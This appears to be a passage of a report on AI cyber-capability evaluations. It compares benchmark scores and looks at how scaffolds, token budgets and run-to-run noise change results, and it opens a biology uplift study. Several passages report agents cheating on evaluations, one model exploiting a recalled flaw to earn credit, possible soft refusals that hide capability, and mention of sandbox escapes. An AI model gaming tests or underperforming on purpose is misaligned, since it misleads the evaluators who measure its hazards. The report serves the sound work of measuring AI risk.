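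Tests that ask agents to reproduce known flaws use real software. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built *CyberGym* from 1,507 flaws that developers had already found in 188 projects. The agent gets the project's code and a written description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that crashes the flawed version of the program but not the repaired one. Real projects are far larger than most puzzles, and their code wasn't written to be solvable. But crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it. Newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym require an exploit, which is a working attack that uses a flaw to do something the program's owner didn't authorise.

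A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent must complete a long chain of steps. It has to explore unfamiliar machines, remember what it learned on earlier ones, and recover when a plan fails. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out that even the hardest capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation, while a real attack can take human experts days or weeks.

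### Four models on questions and on tasks

Meta's report on its Code World Model gives results for the same four open models on the WMDP questions and on three sets of agent tasks, which allows a direct comparison. The first set, Cybench, has 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional competitions. The second uses ten machines from Hack The Box, a website where people practise breaking into deliberately vulnerable machines. The third is a private collection of 12 exercises in which the agent has to take control of a flawed program. Agents had ten attempts at each task.

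| Model | WMDP-Cyber | Cybench tasks solved (of 40) | Hack The Box machines taken over (of 10) | Hack The Box steps completed | Private exercises solved (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 0 | 54.2% | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 0 | 53.7% | 2 |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 | 0 | 41.0% | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 0 | 41.9% | 2 |

The models' order on WMDP is almost completely reversed on Cybench, with a rank correlation of about −0.95. Llama 4 Maverick has the highest WMDP score but solved the fewest Cybench tasks, while gpt-oss-120b has the lowest WMDP score and solved the most. However, the correlation between WMDP and the Hack The Box steps is 0.8.

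Four models are too few to draw firm conclusions from either number. Llama 4 Maverick's nine-point lead over gpt-oss-120b on WMDP is well outside the margin of error of about two points, but its ten-point deficit on Cybench amounts to four tasks and could easily be luck. These results show that a model can have a clear lead on the questions without any visible lead on the tasks, but they don't show that models with more security knowledge are worse hackers.

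Meta's help may explain why results on the Hack The Box steps agree better with the exam. Meta told the agents what kinds of flaw each machine had and which steps to complete. When an agent failed at a step, Meta supplied the result and let it continue. This makes each step more like a separate question and removes much of the planning that distinguishes an attack from a quiz.

The mismatch between gpt-oss-120b's WMDP and Cybench results could be larger than the table suggests. On some Cybench tasks, the model described a general strategy without carrying it out, which Meta calls a possible "soft refusal". This may be why it solved none of the eight hard tasks. If so, it is more capable than its 11 solved tasks indicate, and its low WMDP score is even more misleading.

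The scores differ much more between the tests than the model rankings do. All four models answered between 61% and 71% of the questions correctly, but none took over any Hack The Box machine, even though they completed about half the steps with help. This is roughly what one would expect when taking over a machine requires every step to succeed. On the private exercises, Meta saw agents lose track of long sequences, guess when they could have used a debugging tool, and fail to go beyond widely documented methods. A multiple-choice exam is an especially poor test of the first two problems.

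These results don't undermine Meta's case for releasing Code World Model, because it didn't come first on any of the tests. But anyone who used WMDP alone to pick the model best at hacking would have chosen the one that did worst of the four on Cybench.

### How Cybench and CyberGym filled up

Meta interpreted its low scores as a sign of the limits of frontier models. By the time the report came out in May 2026, the strongest closed models were far more capable than these four.

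Early Cybench scores were around 17%, according to AI World, which also notes that the hardest tasks had taken teams of human experts nearly 25 hours. Successive versions of Claude Opus 4 then scored in the 60s, 70s and 90s. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, solved almost every task when it had 30 attempts, and Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that the benchmark was "no longer useful for tracking capability progression". Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later, scored 100% on the first attempt. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of 55% to 66% for January 2026 was probably too low, as they had warned it might be.

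CyberGym followed the same course. The best agents that Wang, Shi and colleagues tested reproduced about 20% of the flaws. Epoch AI gives a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6. By June 2026, scores had reached 81.8% for GPT-5.5, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security specialists, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 dropped CyberGym because it was saturated.

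Epoch AI suspects that a score of 85% is close to the highest achievable. About 5% of the flaws have descriptions too vague to identify them. The instructions also don't make it very clear that the agent must trigger the described flaw rather than another one. When any crash counts, the best models succeed more than 95% of the time, so triggering the wrong flaw may account for many of their failures.

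A real difference between models barely shows in scores near such a ceiling. GPT-5.5-Cyber beat GPT-5.5 by less than four points on CyberGym. On ExploitGym, where both had plenty of room to improve, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%, a gap of nearly 14 points.

Models now score at or near the maximum on other agent tests too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) retired the company's capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench, a test on web applications, because models had saturated both. It also introduced SRE-Bench, whose 262 challenges require agents to analyse 19 private programs without the source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts. ExploitBench still separated the best models in June 2026, but by September Astra had full marks on it, even at its lowest reasoning setting. According to The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the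 tests built to measure them* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

AISI's own collection of shorter tasks is also almost too easy to measure the newest models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long a task each model can complete with 80% reliability, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. AISI can barely calculate one for the newest models, because only six tasks are longer than eight hours and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted its token limit. AISI keeps that limit partly because success rates without it are too high to measure anything.

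### Attacks on whole networks

AISI built its ranges to measure abilities that separate tasks can't. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of them. The first, The Last Ones, is a corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. The second, Cooling Tower, is an industrial control system (a computer system that runs machinery), and a complete attack on it takes seven steps.

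AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Models completed more steps with larger budgets. On the industrial system, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three.

Counting steps can overstate how much of an attack is complete. The best single run finished 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about six hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so the run covered only 43% of the work. The expert would average 16 minutes on each completed step and 48 minutes on each remaining one. AISI later estimated 20 hours for the whole attack, so these time-based figures are rough.

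Mythos Preview, which came two months after that paper's newest model, completed the whole corporate attack. The table shows how many of ten attempts at each range completed the attack.

| Model | Corporate network | Industrial system |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 | 3 |

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model that is still in development. The later checkpoint was the first model to solve both ranges, and AISI concludes that capability can jump without a new product release. With ten attempts each, though, the difference between three successes and six could be chance. The average number of steps completed is more informative here than the number of complete attacks. At a budget of 100 million tokens, the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps on the corporate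 network, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The first version's failure on Cooling Tower is also weaker evidence than it looks, because AISI found that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, before it reached the industrial equipment. When an agent fails early in a long chain, the test doesn't measure whether it could have managed the later steps.

CyScenarioBench, a similar test from the security company Irregular, covers newer models. It has ten long scenarios, and an attempt succeeds only if the agent completes the whole operation. Epoch AI's collection of earlier results lists Gemini 3 Pro at 0%, Opus 4.8 at 16.6%, Mythos Preview at 29.2% and Mythos 5 at 36.7%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. If the scenarios have stayed the same, this test will also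 soon be too easy for new models.

### Why GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked alike

Epoch AI found that some comparisons between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 used a weaker version of Mythos Preview, which partly explains why it seemed no better at hacking. On AISI's corporate network, that version and GPT-5.5 each completed three attacks. The stronger version, which Anthropic gave to its partners in April 2026, completed six.

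The other cause was saturation, and a simple model shows how strong its effect can be. Suppose a model with ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

This gives an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0% and 100%. Two hypothetical models with abilities of 3 and 4 would score 95% and 98% on a test of difficulty 0, a difference of only about one task if the test had 40 tasks, as Cybench does. On a test of difficulty 3.5, they would score 38% and 62%, which makes the same difference in ability obvious.

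Anthropic later wrote that when it released Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure the model, so the company had to rely on having it search for unknown flaws. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared afterwards. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including these two, into a single index. It lowered the maximum score for tests with faulty or impossible items, counting 95% on CyberGym and 65% on ExploitGym as full marks.

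On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the lead is uncertain. But much of Mythos Preview's improvement came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and a test on financial contracts that run as software. Scores could still rise on all of these except the contracts test, where it exploited everything. The index also leaves out the Cooling Tower result, which favours Mythos Preview, because AISI didn't publish the average number of steps.

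An index of this kind can't give a conclusive answer for every skill, because most of its benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits and very few measure how well it finds flaws.

### Finding a flaw and using it

Anthropic's September system card has results for both skills. In the OSS-Fuzz test, the agent gets one of about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, with no hint about where a flaw might be. It earns partial credit for causing a serious crash and full credit for taking control of the program. In the Firefox test, the agent starts from crashes that an earlier model found in an old version of the browser and has to turn one into a working exploit.

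| Model | Found a flaw (OSS-Fuzz) | Full credit (OSS-Fuzz) | Working exploits (Firefox) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% of trials | 17 | 98.0% of trials |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% of trials | 13 | 88.4% of trials |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% of trials | 4 | 52.4% of trials |

The three models are about equally good at finding flaws, but Mythos 5.1 is much better than Opus 5 at exploiting them. An evaluator who measured only how well the models find flaws would conclude that they were equally hazardous. Even Mythos 5.1 got full credit on only about 2% of the OSS-Fuzz starting points, though its Firefox score is near the maximum.

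Records of real flaws are harder to interpret. Epoch AI looked at 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview to secure their software. They recorded 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so the increase may come from more searching rather than a more capable model. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview too. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, but other AI tools had already checked the code.

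Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Models may have since started to get better at finding flaws again. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, covers Anthropic's report of better results from its November model.

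### Missing defenders

AISI's ranges are easier than many real networks. They have no security staff or defensive software, and an agent isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. The agent also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain first. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside. It doesn't claim to know how the model would do against a well-defended one. The finding still matters, because many real organisations have weak defences.

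*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, and separately on 15 real web applications with 110 flaws. Some of the networks have protective software or honeypots, which are decoys that reveal an intruder. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, did best of the six systems tested, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks.

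When the researchers told the agent where the flaws were and what kind to expect, or gave it similar hints about the networks, those rates rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. Much of the difficulty on the web tasks was therefore in working out where to look, and a test that names the flaw doesn't measure that. The agents got past some defences but also triggered decoys and left warning signs. Since only some networks had defences, the overall rates don't show how much the defences reduced success.

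Irregular's set of 22 short challenges provides a little evidence on the same question. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in two of its three areas (attacking networks, and finding and exploiting flaws). In the third, evasion, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If evasion here means avoiding detection, the skill that matters most against a defended network hardly improved between the two models, and a range without defenders wouldn't have revealed this.

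### Known solutions

An agent may also succeed because it has already seen the answer. A speaker in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* points out that the answers to public capture-the-flag tasks are effectively online, because people who enter hacking competitions like to publish their solutions. Tests built on old security flaws have the same problem, since the fix and often a full explanation are public.

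OpenAI found a clear case of this on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. On one task, GPT-6 Astra failed to build an exploit for the flaw it was supposed to use. It then recalled a different published flaw, exploited it and got full credit. OpenAI thinks such recall may have inflated the model's perfect score.

To check, OpenAI made a new version of the test from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%, compared with 100% and 78.5% on the original. Recall may not explain the whole drop. The new flaws could be harder, and the original test gives partial credit, whereas OpenAI describes the new results in terms of complete exploits. But Astra still leads Sol on flaws that neither could have memorised. While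 working on them, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

ExploitGym deals with the problem by having a judge model check that the agent used the intended flaw. The check depends on the judge's accuracy, and in Anthropic's runs the judge was the same model that had taken the test. The judge needs to be accurate because agents often take shortcuts. AISI reports finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

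### Tests on real software

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* avoids known solutions by using real systems with no planted flaws. The agent has to attack a phone, database or web service to reach a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file. Irregular doesn't tell the agent which flaw to look for, and in many challenges nobody knows beforehand whether there is one. Irregular places a secret value where only a successful attacker could read it, so a program can verify success whatever method the agent used.

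GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predicted difficulty doesn't match the models' results. Sol did about equally well on the first three groups, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. In Meta's Cybench results, three of the four models also solved a larger share of the hard tasks than of the medium ones, though the hard group had only eight tasks. Both sets of labels reflect what is hard for people, or what experts expect to be hard, so "solves tasks up to Hard" is not a reliable description of an AI agent's limit.

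Using real software also makes results harder to compare over time. Once a flaw becomes public, finding it is no longer a discovery, and once the maker repairs it, the challenge may become impossible. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time, so an evaluator tracking progress can't compare a model tested in June with one tested in September. Tests on real software also sometimes leave out its normal protections. In one challenge, Astra took control of a common browser's code engine, but Irregular had switched off the barrier that normally contains such an attack.

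Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (one with all its protections in place), but OpenAI's own experts did. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, web access and up to 64 helper agents, but no ideas of their own. Astra broke into a test version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. Astra gained unauthorised privileges on the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached "Critical", the top level on its scale of cyber capability.

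The two findings are compatible, because Irregular tested Astra without internet access and OpenAI allowed an unusually large effort. OpenAI's results cover only two targets, so they show that Astra can beat hardened software but not how often it would. They also weaken the case for ruling out a capability because an agent failed a test. Astra solved none of Irregular's seven Elite challenges, and from that result alone, someone could reasonably have concluded that it couldn't beat well-protected software.

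## How scaffolds and computing budgets change the result

GPT-6 Astra's contrasting results at Irregular and OpenAI suggest that an agent's score depends on its scaffold and computing budget as well as its model. Agent tests can therefore make a capable model look weak, just as knowledge tests can.

*The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways a scaffold can change a score while the model stays the same. One tool-use benchmark gives the model about 200 words of standing instructions, while a general-purpose scaffold gives it about 2,000, including worked examples and a planning procedure. Scaffolds also differ when the record of a long task exceeds the amount of text a model can take in. Some delete the oldest part and others summarise it, so one agent may lose a clue that another keeps. If a model puts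 a stray comma in a command, a strict scaffold rejects the command and a forgiving one runs it.

### Two weeks of work on one scaffold

The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a leading model to measure the effect on its cybersecurity performance. The institute rewrote the instructions, improved the command-line tool and changed the agent's design to help it with long tasks. Success on the institute's cyber development tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, with the same model and the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed, so the same spending would pay for nearly eight times as many attempts.

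The institute ran one scaffold 15 times and the other 10, so luck probably doesn't explain the gain. But people who tune a scaffold learn the quirks of the tasks they practise on, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks could be smaller. On the other hand, a determined attacker could spend much longer than two weeks.

Scaffolds once made an even bigger difference in software engineering. On SWE-bench, the UK AI Security Institute compared the strongest model in a simple loop with the best agent anyone had built. The gap was widest in late 2024, when scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. A new model in a simple loop typically didn't match the previous generation's best agent, so an evaluator who used only the simple loop would have gotten results at least a generation behind those of the best agents.

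The institute has since seen signs that the two are converging. This may be because newer models need less help from a scaffold, because the benchmark was close to saturation, or because scaffold builders have not caught up with the newest models.

### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of computing budgets. Inference compute is the computing a model does while working on a task, as opposed to during training. The team ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They added existing results for ten models on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks and for five models on its corporate cyber range. The study covered 12 models in all, with five runs per task for each model in each condition.

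They made three simple changes to the usual way of testing. First, they set a much higher token limit, between 5 and 30 million on the main benchmarks, 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million on the range. Second, when a run's record passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model so the run could continue. Third, on the main benchmarks a model could submit up to 999 answers to one task. In half of these runs the scaffold reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

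The main result is a curve of success against tokens. To draw one, an evaluator runs the agent with a high limit and notes how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. Then, for any smaller number of tokens *t*:

success at *t* = runs that had succeeded by *t* / all runs

Suppose five of ten runs succeed, after 0.5, 2, 6, 15 and 40 million tokens. The score is 20% with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per run, 30% with 10 million and 50% with 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 2.5 million would have reported 20% and could not have known that three more runs would succeed with a larger budget.

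The right-hand end of the curve matters most. If the curve is still rising there, the final score is only a lower bound. If it is flat, more tokens probably won't help in that scaffold, though a different scaffold might. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat when it rises by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, so even a small gain counts as rising, such as one from 50% to 50.4% over the last doubling of tokens.

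Scores at the low end of the curve can also be too low. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes agents that have access to their remaining token count and might submit something sooner as the limit approaches. An agent with a real limit of 2.5 million tokens could therefore do better than the first 2.5 million tokens of a longer run suggest.

The table shows how much the higher limits added on the five main benchmarks, averaged over the six models. Where published tests use a range of limits, the gain is measured from the top of that range.

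| Benchmark | Typical token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little partly because evaluators already test them with large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the gain on these benchmarks at about 25% when measured from 1 million tokens instead. HealthBench, by contrast, gained almost nothing even from a budget more than 600 times larger. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

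Cyber tasks showed some of the clearest gains. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, and three of the five models tested on the cyber range were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, apparently because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could get no further and Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack.

AISI's paper on its cyber ranges reports relative gains of up to 59% when the budget rises from 10 to 100 million tokens. On the corporate network, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 9.8 steps to about 16. In results AISI published in April 2026, models were still making progress on that range at 100 million tokens.

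Such budgets are inexpensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests by AISI and Irregular in which the average run with a 50-million-token limit cost AISI around $10 and every run cost less than $60. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. At $10 a run, an agent that succeeded once in 20 attempts would cost its user about $200 per success, which many criminals could afford.

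### Second answers and separate attempts

Letting models submit more than one answer raised success on all five main benchmarks, with gains ranging from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 when they didn't. Part of the improvement comes from generous marking, since a run succeeded if any of its answers was correct. A real user without an answer key wouldn't know which answer to trust. On most benchmarks, success rates fell when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer.

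Whether this marking is realistic depends on the hazard. Someone attacking a computer usually finds out quickly whether an exploit worked, so immediate feedback is realistic. A biology experiment may take days, and its result may be ambiguous. None of the seven benchmarks tests laboratory biology, and AISI thinks gains from extra computing may be weaker where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable. So the study is much better evidence about cyber hazard than about biological hazard.

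Evaluators can also use a computing budget for one long attempt or several short ones. When the team split the same budget into ten runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the six models did worse. Short runs help when a fresh guess might be right, but they can cut off work that needs many steps. The ten 15-minute attempts in Meta's hacking exercises are therefore a poor substitute for one attempt of two and a half hours if the model can use the extra time.

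### Why a low limit hides more of a newer model

An agent needs more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. In cyber and software tasks, AISI finds that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This understates a newer model's lead over an older one, because the newer model could have completed some of those tasks, while the older one would have failed them anyway.

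Suppose a test has 20 short tasks that need less than 1 million tokens each and 20 long ones that need about 20 million each.

| | Short tasks solved | Long tasks solved with enough tokens | Score with a 2.5-million limit | Score with a 50-million limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 15 | 1 | 38% | 40% |
| Newer model | 18 | 14 | 45% | 80% |

With the low limit the newer model looks slightly better, and with the high limit it scores twice as much.

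AISI found a similar effect when it estimated how long a cyber task each model can complete with 80% reliability. For one recent model, the estimate rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours with 50 million. For the strongest models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure must be very uncertain, because the longest task in the suite AISI described in May 2026 took 12 hours. Across models from the past year, the upward trend in these estimates was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. A government that tested only with the smaller budget would underestimate both the size of the hazard and how fast it was growing.

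McFadyen and colleagues report that newer models' advantage comes mostly from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, rather than from using fewer tokens. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

These effects matter most when a test is used to rule out a dangerous capability. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, which in this example would be a little over five. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, warns that a Cybench score with no stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model". Yet McFadyen and colleagues found no token limit in 42 of the 61 published sources they checked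 for their benchmarks.

### Changing one setting at a time

In January 2026 a network of national AI institutes published *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment that varied such settings separately. Teams from Britain, the European Union and Australia tested two unnamed open models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. Each model normally had ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens, a command line and a tool for running Python. One setting the teams varied was temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is.

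| Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Removing the Python tool or the command line | Slightly lower success, not statistically significant. Without the Python tool, token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for E and 120-fold for F |
| Telling the model to reason in steps | Intercode success fell from 67.5% to 62.0% for E and from 56.5% to 55.6% for F |
| Adding a worked example | Intercode success fell to 62.8% for E and 50.8% for F |
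| Raising the temperature | E did worse above 0.85, and F hardly changed |
| Raising the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens | Almost no extra successes |
| Making ten attempts instead of five | Little further reduction in uncertainty |

In the statistical analysis, changing the instructions had no significant effect either. Only the higher temperature had one, and only on Model E. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any setting did.

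The test of tools was limited because the teams removed direct access to Python or the command line but left both installed, and the agents soon found that they could start one from the other. The result shows that direct access to both tools is not much better than direct access to one, but not that an agent can manage without running code. Running code made a large difference to some models in the matched biology tasks.

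Doubling the token limit hardly helped Model E on Cybench, even though it had used up its whole budget in about 81% of its failed attempts. The model was using its tokens unproductively, so running out of them was not strong evidence that the limit was holding it back. Model F more often gave up early.

The two models solved only about 10% and 8% of Cybench attempts under normal conditions, at a time when the best closed models were close to solving the whole set. The findings are therefore compatible with those of AISI and McFadyen's team, who found that older models gained less from larger budgets.

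### When scaffolds and tokens matter little

Strong models don't always benefit from a different scaffold. METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex, the commercial scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models, would outperform its own general-purpose scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in a basic loop. GPT-5 did slightly worse in Codex, though the difference could easily be chance. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, 32 million instead of 8 million, barely changed the result. METR points out that these products are designed for a person who checks in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, even though there was no user.

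A much larger comparison also found that the model affected scores more than the scaffold did. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each in one shared scaffold and in its developer's own. The gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. However, the models ranged from the tiny GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and the scaffold gap was still about nine points out of 100, enough to reorder two close competitors. Leading models can also differ far more than any of these scaffolds did. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

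Other studies find that scaffolds have smaller average effects. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered information, changing the scaffold moved the average score by less than one point, while average scores differed by up to 27 points between models. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an agent solved a software task, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

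But averages can hide large effects on particular models. Inkling, one of the three models in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the most extreme case in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, for which they ran coding models ten times each on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | R2E-Gym scaffold |
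|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |

Devstral-2 looks twice as good as DeepSWE-preview in the minimal scaffold, but the two look equal in the other scaffold. A developer deciding whether to release one model needs to know how that model behaves, so a small average effect across many models is little reassurance.

The result probably also depends on what the evaluator changes. METR compared its general-purpose scaffolds with products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned to their own models, whereas AISI spent its two weeks fitting tools and instructions to one kind of task, hacking. *Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents* supports this explanation with tests in chemistry and materials science, where the type of scaffold made little difference but success depended heavily on whether the tools suited the task. When a model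 already had enough knowledge, a scaffold could add work without improving the result.

In cybersecurity, too, larger budgets do not always improve results. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending, but on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work, more expensive runs did not necessarily do better. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the highest score at comparatively low cost.

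### Noise between identical runs

Some apparent effects of scaffolds and budgets are due to chance. Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, running each one ten times on 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly, did not remove the variation. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small early differences led to different strategies. A reported gain of two or three points may therefore not be real if each agent was run only once.

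Small tests are noisier. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 13 of Cybench's 40 tasks and always succeeds or always fails on the rest. If an evaluator tests it twice, the two scores will differ by five points or more over half the time. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points on a customer-service test, but this was a difference of four tasks out of 15, with one attempt at each. AISI's ten-point gain is more reliable because it comes from repeated runs.

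Repeated runs also show how much a model gains from retrying. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt in the R2E-Gym scaffold. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% is more relevant for an attacker who can see failures and try again safely, while the 34.4% is closer to the chance of success if the first failed attempt would alert the defenders.

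## When high scores overstate the help people get

Knowledge tests may understate what an AI system can do with tools, retries and larger budgets, but they may also overstate how much it helps people. One of the main worries about biology is that a person with little training will ask a model for help and then do the work by hand. A model that answers exam questions well may still guide that person poorly. An uplift study measures the help directly by comparing how well people do a task with and without AI.

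The largest such laboratory study took place in the summer of 2025. Some participants could use OpenAI's o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If test scores translated directly into help, these participants should have done much better than those without o3.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, about four in five of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

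The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums, but not post questions. Everyone had safety training and four hours of practice with AI before the team assigned the groups, and then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

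Participants had five tasks: using a pipette accurately, growing cells, joining pieces of DNA (cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Together the tasks model recovering a virus from its genetic sequence, but the team kept them biologically unconnected, so nobody made anything dangerous. Participants received goals instead of instructions, so they had to work out what to do and which supplies to request. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

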